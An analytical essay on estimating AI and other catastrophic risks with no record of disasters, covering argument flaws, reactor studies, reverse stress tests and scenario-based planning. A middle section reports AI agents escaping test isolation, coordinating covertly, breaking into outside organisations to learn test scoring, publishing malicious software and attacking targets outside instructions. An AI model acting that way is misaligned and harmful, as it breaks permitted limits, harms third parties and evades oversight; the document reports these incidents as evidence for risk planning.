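Suppose an AI company calculates a 1 in 1 million chance that its new model will cause a catastrophe. Reviewers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the company's argument has a serious flaw, in which case the risk would be 1%. The total risk is 0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001, or about 11 in a million, and 10 of those 11 come from the possible flaw. If extra safeguards cut the company's own figure to 1 in 10 million, the total would fall only to about 10 in a million.

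A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Even in hospitals, where lives depend on the arithmetic, studies of drug charts suggest dose errors in 1–2% of cases. In the company's example, a 1% chance of a flaw gives a total of about 101 in a million.

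Ord and colleagues estimate that chance by dividing an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. For an AI company, the theory might be that a system that fails a test of some skill really lacks that skill. The model would be a list of the ways the system could do harm, and the calculations would turn test results into a probability. If the company is 99% sure of the theory, 95% sure that the list is adequate and 99.9% sure of the arithmetic, the chance of a flaw is about 6%. The total is then about 600 in a million. I expect the list to be the weak point, as it usually is when the hazard is new.

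A flawed argument could overstate a risk as easily as understate it, but when the calculated figure is one in a million, the true risk could be much higher and hardly any lower. Ord and colleagues address the objection that no reassurance could ever be enough because every argument might have a flaw. They reply that a second, independent argument helps. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, both fail only one time in a million. Two safety teams that rely on the same test results don't have independent arguments.

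The extreme case comes from particle physics, where some people feared that a collider could create a black hole and destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Suppose the argument behind that figure had only a one in a billion chance of being wrong, and the risk of disaster were one in a million if it was wrong. The total risk would be about 10⁻¹⁵, which is still tiny but is 10²⁵ times the figure he gave. An outsider can therefore learn almost nothing from the stated number except how confident the speaker is in the physics.

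This correction matters only for very small probabilities. Experts in the 272-person Delphi study gave a 21% chance of catastrophic harm from AI-related weapons and cyberattacks, and a small chance of error in their reasoning would hardly change that figure. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) similarly argues that the probabilities people claim for AI disasters are far from tiny, in response to those who dismiss AI risk as tiny probabilities multiplied by enormous stakes. Ord and colleagues' formula is mostly useful for checking reassuring numbers, such as those behind a developer's claim that a release is safe.

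### Histories with no survivors

A record may also be empty because the disaster leaves nobody alive to record it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper on extinction risks. Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets, where each has a 50% chance of suffering some disaster in a given century and people survive it only 10% of the time. About 500 planets escape the disaster, and about 50 suffer it and survive. Of the 550 planets that still have historians, 50, or 9%, have the disaster in their records. Historians who treated that 9% as the risk would underestimate it by more than a factor of five, and if nobody ever survived the disaster, they would find no record of it at all.

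If *P* is the chance of the disaster and *Q* is the chance of surviving it, the share of surviving planets that have had the disaster is *PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*). That share approaches zero as *Q* does, even if *P* is large. On this view, a history without disasters is weak evidence of safety from the worst ones.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues against that conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). Survivorship bias misleads people who overlook how their sample was selected, such as an investor who studies only the funds still trading. But people who look at their own past also have their survival as evidence, and survival is less likely when the risk is high.

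The chance that a planet has both living people and an empty record is the chance that the disaster didn't happen. With the same numbers, that is 50% if the risk is 50% and 99% if the risk is 1%, regardless of *Q*. An empty record therefore favours the lower risk by about 2 to 1, whether the disaster kills everybody or nobody.

Defenders of the shadow can reply that nobody could observe their own extinction, so observing survival teaches them nothing. A standard counterexample is a prisoner who survives a firing squad because all fifty marksmen miss. The prisoner could not have observed being killed, but would still be right to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. Thomas seems to have the stronger argument, although philosophers still dispute how to reason in a universe so large that somebody survives almost anything.

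An official can plan without settling this question. The anthropic shadow concerns disasters that leave few or no observers, and an attack on forty hospitals would leave many. Even if Thomas is entirely right, 3.7 years without an event are still consistent with a rate of 0.8 a year.

### Forecasts that nobody can score

Without a track record, planners can turn to expert forecasts. They can correct for overconfidence if they know how often the experts have been wrong, but nobody knows this for catastrophes. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The participants argued for months, but their forecasts hardly converged.

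Time won't settle the disagreement either. If humanity goes extinct by 2100, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. If it survives, the result will favour the superforecasters by only 1.03 to 1, because they gave survival a 99.62% chance and the experts gave it 97%.

A researcher could test forecasters on other rare events. If a forecaster gives each of 600 unrelated disasters a 0.5% probability, about three should happen, and fifteen would show that the forecaster's probabilities were far too low. This test would be worthwhile, but it would measure a general feel for small probabilities, and a person can have that and still misunderstand how AI systems behave. Scores on short-term AI questions have a similar limit, because someone who correctly predicts next year's test results may not understand the risk of an AI disaster.

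*Big Bang, Low Bar* defends the use of rough expert probabilities anyway. Its example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching. The engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on, but NASA still had to choose between launching and waiting. When doing nothing is one of the options, decision-makers have to use whatever estimates exist. This is a good argument for listening to experts, but it doesn't show that a planner can distinguish the experts' 95th percentile from their 99th.

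### What the British risk assessment leaves out

The UK's National Security Risk Assessment, the confidential document behind the public register, has had a time horizon, a minimum likelihood and a separate treatment of chronic risks. Limits like these can filter out risks that have no track record.

In 2021, UK officials assessed every risk over a two-year horizon, according to the House of Lords committee report *Preparing for Extreme Risks*. They have since extended the horizon to five years, except for deliberate attacks. In a debate on the report, a peer quoted the government's chief scientific adviser, Sir Patrick Vallance, as saying, "If you take a two year outlook, you get the wrong answer" (Parallel Parliament, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, 2023).

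The likelihood score of a growing risk depends on the period assessed. Suppose the chance of some AI emergency is 0.1% this year and doubles every year. The chance of at least one is 0.3% over two years, 3% over five and 23% over eight. On the scale in the UK government's 2026 guide, which runs from 1 (below 0.2%) to 5 (above 25%), the same risk would score 2 over two years, 3 over five and 4 over eight.

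The likelihood floor appears in the internal method document that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published. Officials generally needed evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that the event would happen in the next year. (The document also gives the floor as 0.00001%, which is 1 in 10 million and presumably a slip for 0.001%.) The extract is undated and describes the older two-year horizon, so the floor may have changed. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) treats the floor as current.

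No historical record is long enough to show whether the likelihood of an AI catastrophe is above or below this floor. By the rule of three, it would take 300,000 years without a catastrophe to show that the annual rate is below 1 in 100,000. Officials would have to rely on expert judgement, and most published expert estimates are far above the floor. The main obstacle to including the risk may be that the document also leaves out risks when there is not enough evidence to assess them. That rule can exclude a risk because it is new, even if nobody thinks it is unlikely.

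Officials could include a deliberate attack without a 1 in 100,000 estimate if they had credible evidence that somebody intended to carry it out and was able to, and that the UK was vulnerable. The gang that attacks hospitals would probably qualify. A capability jump has no attacker, so anyone who wanted to include one would have to give a probability.

The third limit is the chronic label. The Cabinet Office removed chronic risks from the 2022 assessment, and in July 2025 the UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* listed 26 of them separately, including AI. Mengesha and colleagues argue that the horizon, the floor and the chronic label together exclude, by definition, the hard-to-anticipate emergencies that AI could cause. That is slightly too strong, because their two-year horizon is out of date for accidents and officials must consider AI when they assess sudden emergencies. But that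 requirement starts from emergencies that are already listed, so it is a poor way to discover new ones.

The limits have sensible reasons. A register of every conceivable disaster would be useless for setting priorities, so the assessment is deliberately limited to representative scenarios whose consequences many other emergencies share. Much of the harm from AI may also be gradual. The older method document contains a partial remedy, an instruction to write a chronic risk's worst case as an increase over a stated period. The hospital official could write a scenario in which successful AI-assisted attacks on hospitals triple within twelve months.

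Political incentives make it harder to extend the time horizon. The statistician Sir David Spiegelhalter and his colleague Alexandra Freeman told the Lords committee that governments have little incentive to prepare for any one major risk because it is unlikely to occur during their term. A 1-in-100-year event has about a 5% chance of happening in a five-year parliament, so a minister who prepares for it will usually look wasteful.

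### Reactor odds without reactor accidents

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, usually called WASH-1400, was an ambitious attempt to calculate a disaster's odds without a record of disasters. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led it for the US government. American commercial reactors had run for only about 200 reactor-years, and none of the large water-cooled reactors it studied had melted down. The rule of three would have supported an upper limit of 3 / 200, or about 1 meltdown in 67 reactor-years.

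Rasmussen's team estimated 1 in 20,000, about 300 times lower. They had no meltdowns to count, but industry had plenty of data on failures of parts such as pumps and valves. The team drew trees of events that could lead to a meltdown, such as a pipe leaking, then a pump failing to start, then an operator closing the wrong valve, and multiplied the failure rates along each branch. The study's public summary put the chance of an accident that killed 1,000 people at about one in a million a year for 100 reactors, the same as for meteorites.

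In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis examined the study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The group praised the method but could not determine whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. It was certain that the study had "greatly understated" its error bands. One difficulty was that several parts can fail from a common cause. If two pumps each fail once in 1,000 attempts and fail independently, both fail once in a million. If a fire also disables both once in 10,000 attempts, the joint failure becomes about 100 times as likely. In 1975, a fire that a worker started with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged the cables of many safety systems at once.

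The commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979. Two months later, about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American reactors had run for fewer than 500 reactor-years by then, so at a rate of 1 meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of one by that date was at most 2.5%.

The longer record fits the study better. The United States has now accumulated roughly 5,000 reactor-years with that one meltdown. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, there would be about a 22% chance of at least one meltdown over that period, so the record is weak evidence against the study. With only one event, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900.

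Worldwide, the answer depends on whether one counts accidents or melted reactors. The study's rate implies one meltdown in about 20,000 reactor-years, the world's total so far. At that rate, the chance of at least three accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) is 8%. But three reactors melted at Fukushima, where the tsunami was another common cause, and the chance of five or more melted reactors is only 0.4%. Including smaller accidents would raise either count. Neither count is a fair test, because Chernobyl's design was very different from the American ones Rasmussen's team had studied. After half a century, the evidence still doesn't show whether the original estimate was about right or too low by a factor of ten.

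The study did better at ranking dangers. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but Rasmussen's team found that small leaks and human mistakes contributed more to the risk. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, and operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. A planner who had ignored the 1 in 20,000 estimate and used the study's trees to choose exercises would have practised for something close to the real accident.

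### Near misses as data

WASH-1400 suggests the best reply to the points above, which is that a system with no record of disasters has usually had smaller failures. Parts break, safeguards fail and operators make mistakes that happen not to matter, and each incident provides information about the disaster it could have led to.

The reactor industry turned this into a method after the Lewis review. Analysts estimate the chance that each near miss would have become a meltdown if the remaining safeguards had performed as they usually do, then add up these chances and divide by the number of reactor-years. Three near misses in 100 reactor-years, with chances of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, would give 0.111 / 100, or about 1 meltdown in 900 reactor-years.

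A 1982 study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission applied the method to American reactors from 1969 to 1979. It estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, which is 34 to 90 times the WASH-1400 figure. The industry objected that this was much too high. At the lower rate, American reactors should have had about eight more meltdowns since 1979, but they have had none. Either the estimate was too high or operators made reactors much safer after Three Mile Island, and probably both. Near misses were therefore a better warning than the earlier absence of meltdowns, but the estimate based on them became outdated because people acted on them.

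People don't always act on a near miss. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power and suffered no damage. Nobody passed an effective warning to Three Mile Island, where operators also cut back the emergency cooling eighteen months later.

A near miss can also reassure people who should be worried. Before the *Challenger* accident, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, a record that by itself is consistent with a failure rate of up to 12% a flight. On several of those flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the booster rockets. In one case the gas burned about a third of the way through a ring, and managers described this as a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, objected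 that the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all. He found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68.

### The agents that left their tests

AI now has near misses of its own. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's August 2026 investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

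On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that month that one of the models had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

Before 2026, a planner who wrote a scenario in which AI agents left a test and attacked an outside company would have had to argue that it was imaginable. With these incidents, it has now happened at two leading developers, so planners don't need a forecaster's probability for the first step in many loss-of-control scenarios.

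Four break-ins in about four months also give a rough rate of 12 a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 31. But the three at Anthropic all involved misconfigured tests, so they may be closer to one failure than to three, much like the reactor failures at Fukushima. Counting two failures instead of four gives an interval of about 0.7 to 22 a year. Both counts include only break-ins that the companies noticed and chose to publish.

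The chance that a break-in becomes a catastrophe is much harder to estimate. Multiplying it by the rate of break-ins gives the rate of catastrophes. At 12 break-ins a year, a chance of 1 in 100 gives about one catastrophe every eight years, and a chance of 1 in 10,000 gives about one every 800 years. Four break-ins without a catastrophe can show only that the chance is probably below 53%.

Reactor analysts fill this gap with what they know about the remaining pumps and valves, but AI planners have no equivalent. Wisakanto and colleagues note that engineers can't divide a modern AI model into components with known failure rates, and they recommend estimates in broad bands, such as whole powers of ten. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difficulty to training, which adjusts billions of values to fit data and leaves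 even the developer with no blueprint to reason from. After a break-in, the remaining safeguards are mostly the agents' own aims and the speed of the human response. The agents at Hugging Face seem to have aimed for a better score, but nobody can work out from this how often future agents will have worse aims.

Because this evidence comes from tests, it could overstate or understate the risk in ordinary use. Developers had asked these agents to practise hacking, so ordinary users' agents may be much less likely to attack anyone. But a company probably watches a test more closely than it could watch millions of customers. Conditions have also changed since the tests, because both companies paused some of their work and tightened their controls.

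Simulated tests avoid part of the counting problem because researchers know how many runs they made. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In a full simulation, the model attacked targets outside its instructions in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers can use counts like this to spot a worsening trend within weeks, while a record of real disasters would take decades to show one.

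But the rule of three again limits what tests can show when no attack occurs. If a later model completes 3,000 simulated runs without such an attack, the institute can say that the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000 runs. If the simulation resembled real use, a company whose customers start a million runs a day could still see up to 1,000 attacks a day. The simulation might not resemble real use, particularly if the model can tell that it is in a test.

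Near misses are most useful for filling in the details of a scenario, such as how many agents fail together and how long the developer takes to recognise them as its own. About 700 of 1,200 agents joined the Hugging Face attack. If each had independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of joining, about one would have done so, so a planner should assume that copies of the same model, in contact with one another, will fail together. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI recognised on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents were probably responsible. A scenario in which the developer says on the first morning that its agents are to blame would move much faster than this real case did.

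## Choosing severity when no percentile can be trusted

A planner can use the Hugging Face attack to describe how AI agents might fail together, but not to judge whether 700 agents is a severe number or a mild one. With no track record and no forecasts that anyone can score, the planner has to choose a severity level without a percentile. One way is to assume the plan has failed and work backwards to what could have caused it. The planner can also compare what a government would need to do in many different crises, or ask insurers to price detailed disaster scenarios.

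### Working backwards from failure

A reverse stress test has three steps:

1. Define the failure of the plan as a number.
2. Find the smallest shocks that would cause it.
3. Judge whether the evidence rules those shocks out.

Suppose a national incident-response team can handle 40 serious intrusions a week. At present 100 gangs each attack ten organisations a week, and 2% of those 1,000 attempts succeed, so the team deals with about 20. The plan fails in any week with more than 40. If each gang keeps making ten attempts, the table shows how far the success rate would have to rise:

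| Gangs | Attempts a week | Success rate at which the average reaches 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 4.0% |
| 125 | 1,250 | 3.2% |
| 150 | 1,500 | 2.7% |
| 200 | 2,000 | 2.0% |

Neither number has to double. If the number of gangs and the success rate both rose by about 42%, the average would pass 40.

The table still understates the team's risk, because some weeks are worse than average. If intrusions happen independently and average 30 a week, the team has an 82% chance of at least one week above 40 during a year. At an average of 25 the chance is 10%, and at 20 it is about 0.1%. The smallest shock that matters is therefore a rise of between a quarter and a half. The true chances are probably higher, because real intrusions cluster when several gangs exploit the same new software flaw in the same week.

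The official then has to judge whether they can rule out such a rise. If a new model cut the cost of attacks as sharply as OpenAI says its November model cut the cost of professional work, each gang could afford three times as many attempts. The average would then reach 60 even if no attacker became more skilled. Nobody knows the probability of this, but the official has no evidence against it, so the severe scenario should go above 40.

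The same steps work for a capability jump. If safety testers need eight weeks to examine a new model, their plan fails whenever they get less than eight weeks' warning, however capable the model is. The official could spend months arguing over index points and miss that the plan depends most on the release date.

Aikman, whose essay for the Systemic Risk Centre criticised bank tests as too reassuring, recommends reverse tests because they make supervisors ask what would break the system. He thinks they are especially good at finding shocks that do little damage separately but a great deal together.

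### The scenarios that European banks chose

The main objection to reverse stress tests is that people can find only the failures they think of. A large European exercise provides some evidence on this. On 12 December 2025, the European Central Bank (ECB) announced that it would set a loss for 110 banks and have each bank design a geopolitical crisis that would cause it (Regulation Tomorrow, *ECB to conduct reverse geopolitical risk stress test*, 2025).

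In May, the ECB said that a war in Iran was raising energy prices and disrupting growth (DPA, *Iran war poses tough test to financial markets, ECB warns*, 2026). In June, Pielichata wrote in *Crisis?* (2026) that the exercise had missed the trouble in the Strait of Hormuz, a narrow passage through which much of the world's oil travels. Some banks had focused mainly on tariffs.

The final results are more favorable to the banks. ECB Banking Supervision's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (July 2026) reports that about a quarter of them named a Middle East conflict that included the closure of the strait. Some may have written their scenarios after the war began, so this is weak evidence of foresight. But the ECB had asked each bank for the scenario that mattered most to it, not necessarily the most likely one. A bank that lends mainly to exporters could sensibly choose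 tariffs. It seems that most banks didn't name the shock that occurred, but that this wasn't a failure of the exercise.

The ECB based its severity level on past crises. It told banks to assume that their capital ratios would fall by at least 3 percentage points. Over the previous 15 to 20 years, when a European banking sector lost capital in a given year, the median fall was about 2.25 to 2.5 points. About a fifth of the banks chose a larger fall. A fall of 3 points would leave most of the banks far from collapse, so the exercise revealed more about the effects of a crisis than about what would make a bank fail.

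The best reply to the objection is that a reverse test can expose a weakness even if its scenario is wrong. About 40% of the banks planned to sell loans or other assets in the crisis, and 22% planned to raise new capital. The ECB warned that such measures may not work if many banks try them at once. Several banks also showed almost no strain on their cash despite heavy losses. These weaknesses would matter as much in a war over Taiwan as in one over Hormuz.

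The banks also needed shocks of very different sizes to produce the same loss. As ECB Banking Supervision notes, a bank that needs an implausibly severe shock may be unusually safe, or its model may understate losses. The incident-response team should be equally suspicious if only a fiftyfold rise in attacks seems able to break its plan. The team can give hospital managers, security specialists and software suppliers the same definition of failure, and have each group write its own scenario before seeing those of the other groups.

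### What a government must be able to do

Mengesha and colleagues start from the capabilities a government would need in an AI crisis. Their method doesn't require likelihood estimates, so it can include risks that the UK assessment's limits may exclude.

This approach draws on robust decision making, which researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, set out in 2003. Analysts test a plan against many possible futures, look for the conditions in which it does badly, change the plan and repeat. They prefer a plan that does acceptably in most futures to one that does best in the most likely future and terribly in the rest. Similar methods have shaped American defence planning and Dutch flood protection.

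The planner first builds a library of scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues use four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, AI-assisted biological attacks, AI-assisted cyberattacks, and the use of AI to concentrate power. For each class they choose three features with two possible values each, which gives eight combinations per class. The features for cyberattacks are whether anyone intended the harm, whether few or many people have access to the AI capability, and whether the AI acts by itself or a person approves the decisive step. The hospital gang fits a combination with intended harm. An AI agent that accidentally releases a worm during a test fits another combination, and an official who thinks only about criminals might never write that scenario.

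They try to include a scenario for every combination, so that the scenarios differ as much as possible, and if several fit the same combination, they choose the most severe. They then grade each scenario's severity as national, globally catastrophic or existential. Eight combinations in each of four classes would make 32 scenarios, but the library has 28 by their main count, so a few combinations seem to have none.

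The next step is to list capabilities. Each consists of an action and a target, such as cutting off access to computing power. For every capability in every scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions, called gates, and then uses two three-point scales:

- **Applicable:** Does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- **Deployable:** Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation?
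- **Necessary:** Would the response fail without it because nothing else could replace it?
- **Effectiveness:** Would it make a negligible, partial or major difference?
- **Externalities:** Would using it do low, significant or severe harm to others?

The power to make a cloud company shut down the servers that the hospital gang rents is an applicable capability. It isn't deployable if ministers would first need a new law, and it isn't necessary if hospitals can block the servers themselves. It is partly effective, because the gang can rent other servers, and it does significant harm if the company's other customers lose their service.

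Timing affects these ratings. The rater looks for the earliest moment when action is needed, a well-meaning government would know to act, and the action could reach its target. If the government learns of the attack on the third day, the rater can't give the shutdown credit for what it might have prevented on the first.

The government then chooses a rule for deciding which capabilities to build:

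| Decision rule | When a capability counts in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No regret | It is applicable, at least partly effective and does no severe harm |
| Decisive only | It makes a major difference and does no severe harm |
| Do no harm | It is at least partly effective and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It is necessary and at least partly effective |
| Worst case | It is necessary and at least partly effective, and the scenario is existential |

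A capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it matters. The worst-case rule works like insurance against only the most severe outcomes.

### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues tried the method themselves but rated only 13 of their 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Organising the government's own institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under most of the rules. If a full study confirmed this, governments could start on those two before agreeing how much risk they were willing to take.

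Some of this agreement probably arises because every rule except "decisive only" accepts a partly effective capability, so anything that helps a little in most crises tends to do well. Under "decisive only", organising institutions counted in 4% of scenarios, while stopping the deployment of an AI system counted in 32%. An official who wants to stop a crisis and one who wants to manage it may therefore still disagree about which capabilities to buy.

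Scenarios graded globally catastrophic needed nine of the 13 capabilities. Those graded existential also needed the other four, which were all ways of containing an AI system by cutting off its computing power, the model itself, its deployment or the infrastructure it uses. A minister considering the higher grade could therefore see a short list of what the extra money would buy. The list may be incomplete because the team had not yet graded the severity of the cyber scenarios and had 52 capabilities left to rate.

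The raters judged that a government would need to prepare all but one of the 13 capabilities in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, with no substitutes, so a government that had built 11 might still fail. Biological scenarios required few of the capabilities, and governments seemed better able to improvise in biological and cyber crises by using existing institutions. Every scenario fitted at least two of the five worlds in *AI Scenarios 2030*, though the library as a whole suited Take-Off better than Slow Burn.

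The main objection is that these ratings are guesses. No government has tried to contain a runaway AI system, so nobody has seen whether it works. Mengesha and colleagues accept this and describe their rankings as tentative. They defend the coarse scales because a few raters can sort capabilities into three groups more reliably than they can score them out of 100. The ratings are also easier to check than a percentile, because an official can find out within a month whether a minister has the legal power to shut down a server, but can never find out whether an attack was really a 1-in-200-year event.

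A full study would require rating 1,820 combinations of 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios, so Mengesha and colleagues suggest giving each rater only some of them, with enough overlap to show where raters disagree. They also tried AI models as raters, but would have to check the models' ratings against those of experts before relying on them. Even a full study would produce only a rough order of priorities for a generic government. It would not cover what each capability costs or what a particular country already has.

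### Asking insurers to price a story

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, try to recover some numbers. They worry about what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to treat the worst event on record as the worst that could happen. Planners who study only past attacks can estimate the chance of another WannaCry, but have nowhere to enter a kind of attack that nobody has seen or thought of. Carpenter and colleagues therefore join scenario writing to insurance underwriting, the work of estimating how likely a loss is and how large it would be:

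1. An agency writes a detailed story of one catastrophe, including who acts, in what order and where.
2. Underwriters estimate its probability and the losses it would cause.
3. They also update their estimates for catastrophes that have really happened.
4. The agency combines the estimates for real and imagined catastrophes.
5. It publishes the story and the numbers.
6. It writes another story and repeats the process.

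The US Treasury's terrorism insurance programme has run a partly similar exercise. It asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, and gave them the street corner, the time and the wind direction. For the hospital attack, the agency would name the software supplier the gang used, the hospitals affected and the days each spent without records.

A useful story also includes an earlier decision that would have prevented the catastrophe if made differently. Someone other than the writer should estimate how likely the story is, because a writer who has spent a month on a disaster may find it hard to call it unlikely.

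Carpenter and colleagues combine the estimates using a Lévy process, a mathematical description of something that drifts steadily, wobbles a little at random and occasionally jumps. The jumps represent catastrophes, which arrive randomly at some average rate and vary in size. The expected yearly loss from one kind of catastrophe is its yearly rate multiplied by its average size, and planners can add the expected losses from different kinds.

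Suppose underwriters price three stories about attacks on hospitals:

| Story | Yearly chance | Loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware at several hospitals | 1 in 20 | £300 million | £15 million |
| Attack through a shared supplier | 1 in 50 | £2 billion | £40 million |
| Runaway AI agents | 1 in 200 | £20 billion | £100 million |

If only the ransomware attack has happened before, an analyst who counts only past events would report £15 million a year instead of £155 million. Although two of the three events have never occurred, the official can also add the rates of the two larger ones to get a severity level with a rough return period, in this case a loss of at least £2 billion about once in 40 years.

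The stories must not overlap, or the official will count some attacks twice in the sum. Adding detail to a story makes its losses easier to estimate but the story itself less likely. Insurers can estimate the losses from a bomb on a named street corner at 11 o'clock far more easily than those from "a terrorist attack", but the chance of that exact bomb is almost zero. So the agency has to ask for the losses in the specific story and the probability of the whole class of events it represents.

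### Do the underwriters know more?

Underwriters have no record of AI catastrophes either. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an imagined disaster provides "no reality check" on the estimated loss. They account for this by adding random errors that average zero, so that overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Under this assumption, the method's answers are less precise but still right on average. But if all the underwriters make the same mistake, perhaps because they use the same model of how attacks spread, consulting more underwriters won't correct it.

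Carpenter and colleagues also show mathematically that an analyst who doesn't speculate will underestimate the risk, but they measure the underestimate against the speculators' own figures. In the example, an analyst who anticipated 30% of the £140 million from the two imagined events would underestimate the risk by £98 million only if the £140 million was right.

The simple form of the Lévy process assumes that catastrophes occur at a constant rate and independently of one another. These assumptions fit AI poorly, since the systems keep changing and one leaked hacking tool can lead to several attacks. The method also requires losses to have a finite average, which rules out the heaviest tails.

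An academic's comment piece, *The ECB’s geopolitical stress test needs a price*, argues that only a market can show what insurance against geopolitical losses should cost, and that no such market exists. The same problem applies to most AI catastrophes. Underwriters normally have a reason to be accurate because they lose money on badly priced policies, but an underwriter who fills in a form about runaway AI agents loses no money if the estimate is wrong.

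The best defence of the method is that underwriters know more about losses than about probabilities. They have data on the daily cost of a closed operating theatre, even if they have none on AI agents that close it. The American terrorism exercise makes use of this knowledge, since insurers mainly estimate how much they would lose. The official should therefore use the underwriters' loss estimates and treat their probabilities as one more set of expert opinions, expressed in broad bands such as "between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000".

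### How a list of scenarios acts as a set of weights

Mengesha and colleagues give every scenario the same weight, because choosing weights would mean predicting which crises are likely. They concede that equal weighting isn't neutral. If nine out of ten scenarios are cyberattacks, cyber defences will rank highest.

The United States already had this problem in the mid-2000s, when the government derived a national list of emergency capabilities from 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism. Suppose that better intelligence on terrorist groups helps only in those 12 scenarios, while emergency shelters help in two of the 12 and in all three others. If each scenario counts equally, intelligence scores 80% and shelters 33%. If the terrorism scenarios together get half the weight, intelligence scores 50% and shelters 58%.

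Adding more scenarios helps only to a point, because people can usually reason through the combinations of only about four to six features. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI strategy, describes one study with 14 uncertain features and more than 15 million possible combinations. Another study had 486 combinations and examined each feature separately, which made the work possible but could miss dangers that appear only when features combine.

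A better answer is to find the weight at which the decision changes. In the American example, intelligence beats shelters only if terrorism deserves more than about 55% of the weight. Officials who disagree over whether it deserves 60% or 90% can still agree to buy intelligence. If their estimates are 40% and 70%, it would be worth paying for a forecast of whether the weight is above that threshold. Convergence Analysis similarly argues that likelihood matters again once no strategy works in every scenario.

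### When to stop imagining worse

Somebody can always describe a more severe attack, so planners who don't use percentiles need another way to decide where to stop. The simplest is to prepare for increasingly severe scenarios until the budget runs out. Every organisation does this to some extent, and it at least produces a plan that someone can carry out. But a budget cut doesn't make attacks less severe, so planners should record the severity level they couldn't afford to prepare for.

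The official could instead stop raising the severity at the point where no measure would help, as when every computer in the country stops for a year. But the official may think nothing would help only because nothing their own department controls would. In one scenario from Mengesha and colleagues' library, about a race to build advanced AI, none of the rated capabilities was indispensable. They suggest that their list may be missing a capability, or that the problem calls for something other than an emergency response. The official should therefore pass a scenario that seems hopeless to whoever might be able to prevent it.

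A third rule uses regret, the difference between what a plan costs in a scenario and what the best available plan would have cost. The official works out each plan's largest regret and picks the plan for which it is smallest. The invented figures below include both the price of the plan and the remaining damage, in millions of pounds:

| Plan (price) | 10 hospitals attacked | 40 hospitals | 150 hospitals | Largest regret |
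|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (£10 million) | 20 | 210 | 1,010 | 260 |
| Strong (£40 million) | 45 | 100 | 840 | 90 |
| Maximum (£150 million) | 155 | 190 | 750 | 135 |

The Strong plan is the best choice. If 150 hospitals lose their records, the official will wish they had bought the Maximum plan, which would have saved £90 million. But if only ten do, the Maximum plan would have wasted £110 million. An official who looked only at the worst-case column would buy the Maximum plan.

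Regret can be calculated without probabilities, and if every plan leaves the same damage in a scenario, that scenario gives no reason to buy a more expensive plan. However, the choice still depends on which scenarios are on the list. Suppose a colleague adds an attack on every hospital in the country, in which the Strong plan's total is £2,040 million and the Maximum plan's is £1,650 million. The Strong plan's largest regret rises to £390 million, and the Maximum plan becomes the one with the smallest largest regret. Someone who wants a larger budget could therefore get one by adding a more severe scenario.

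The official can guard against this by asking how likely the new attack would have to be to justify the Maximum plan. If the only other possibility were an attack on ten hospitals, the plan would be worth buying at a probability above 22%, the point at which the chance of saving £390 million balances the chance of wasting £110 million. Few people would defend a figure that high for an attack on every hospital. The decision is the same whether the true figure is 0.1% or 5%, so the official doesn't need to know which is right.

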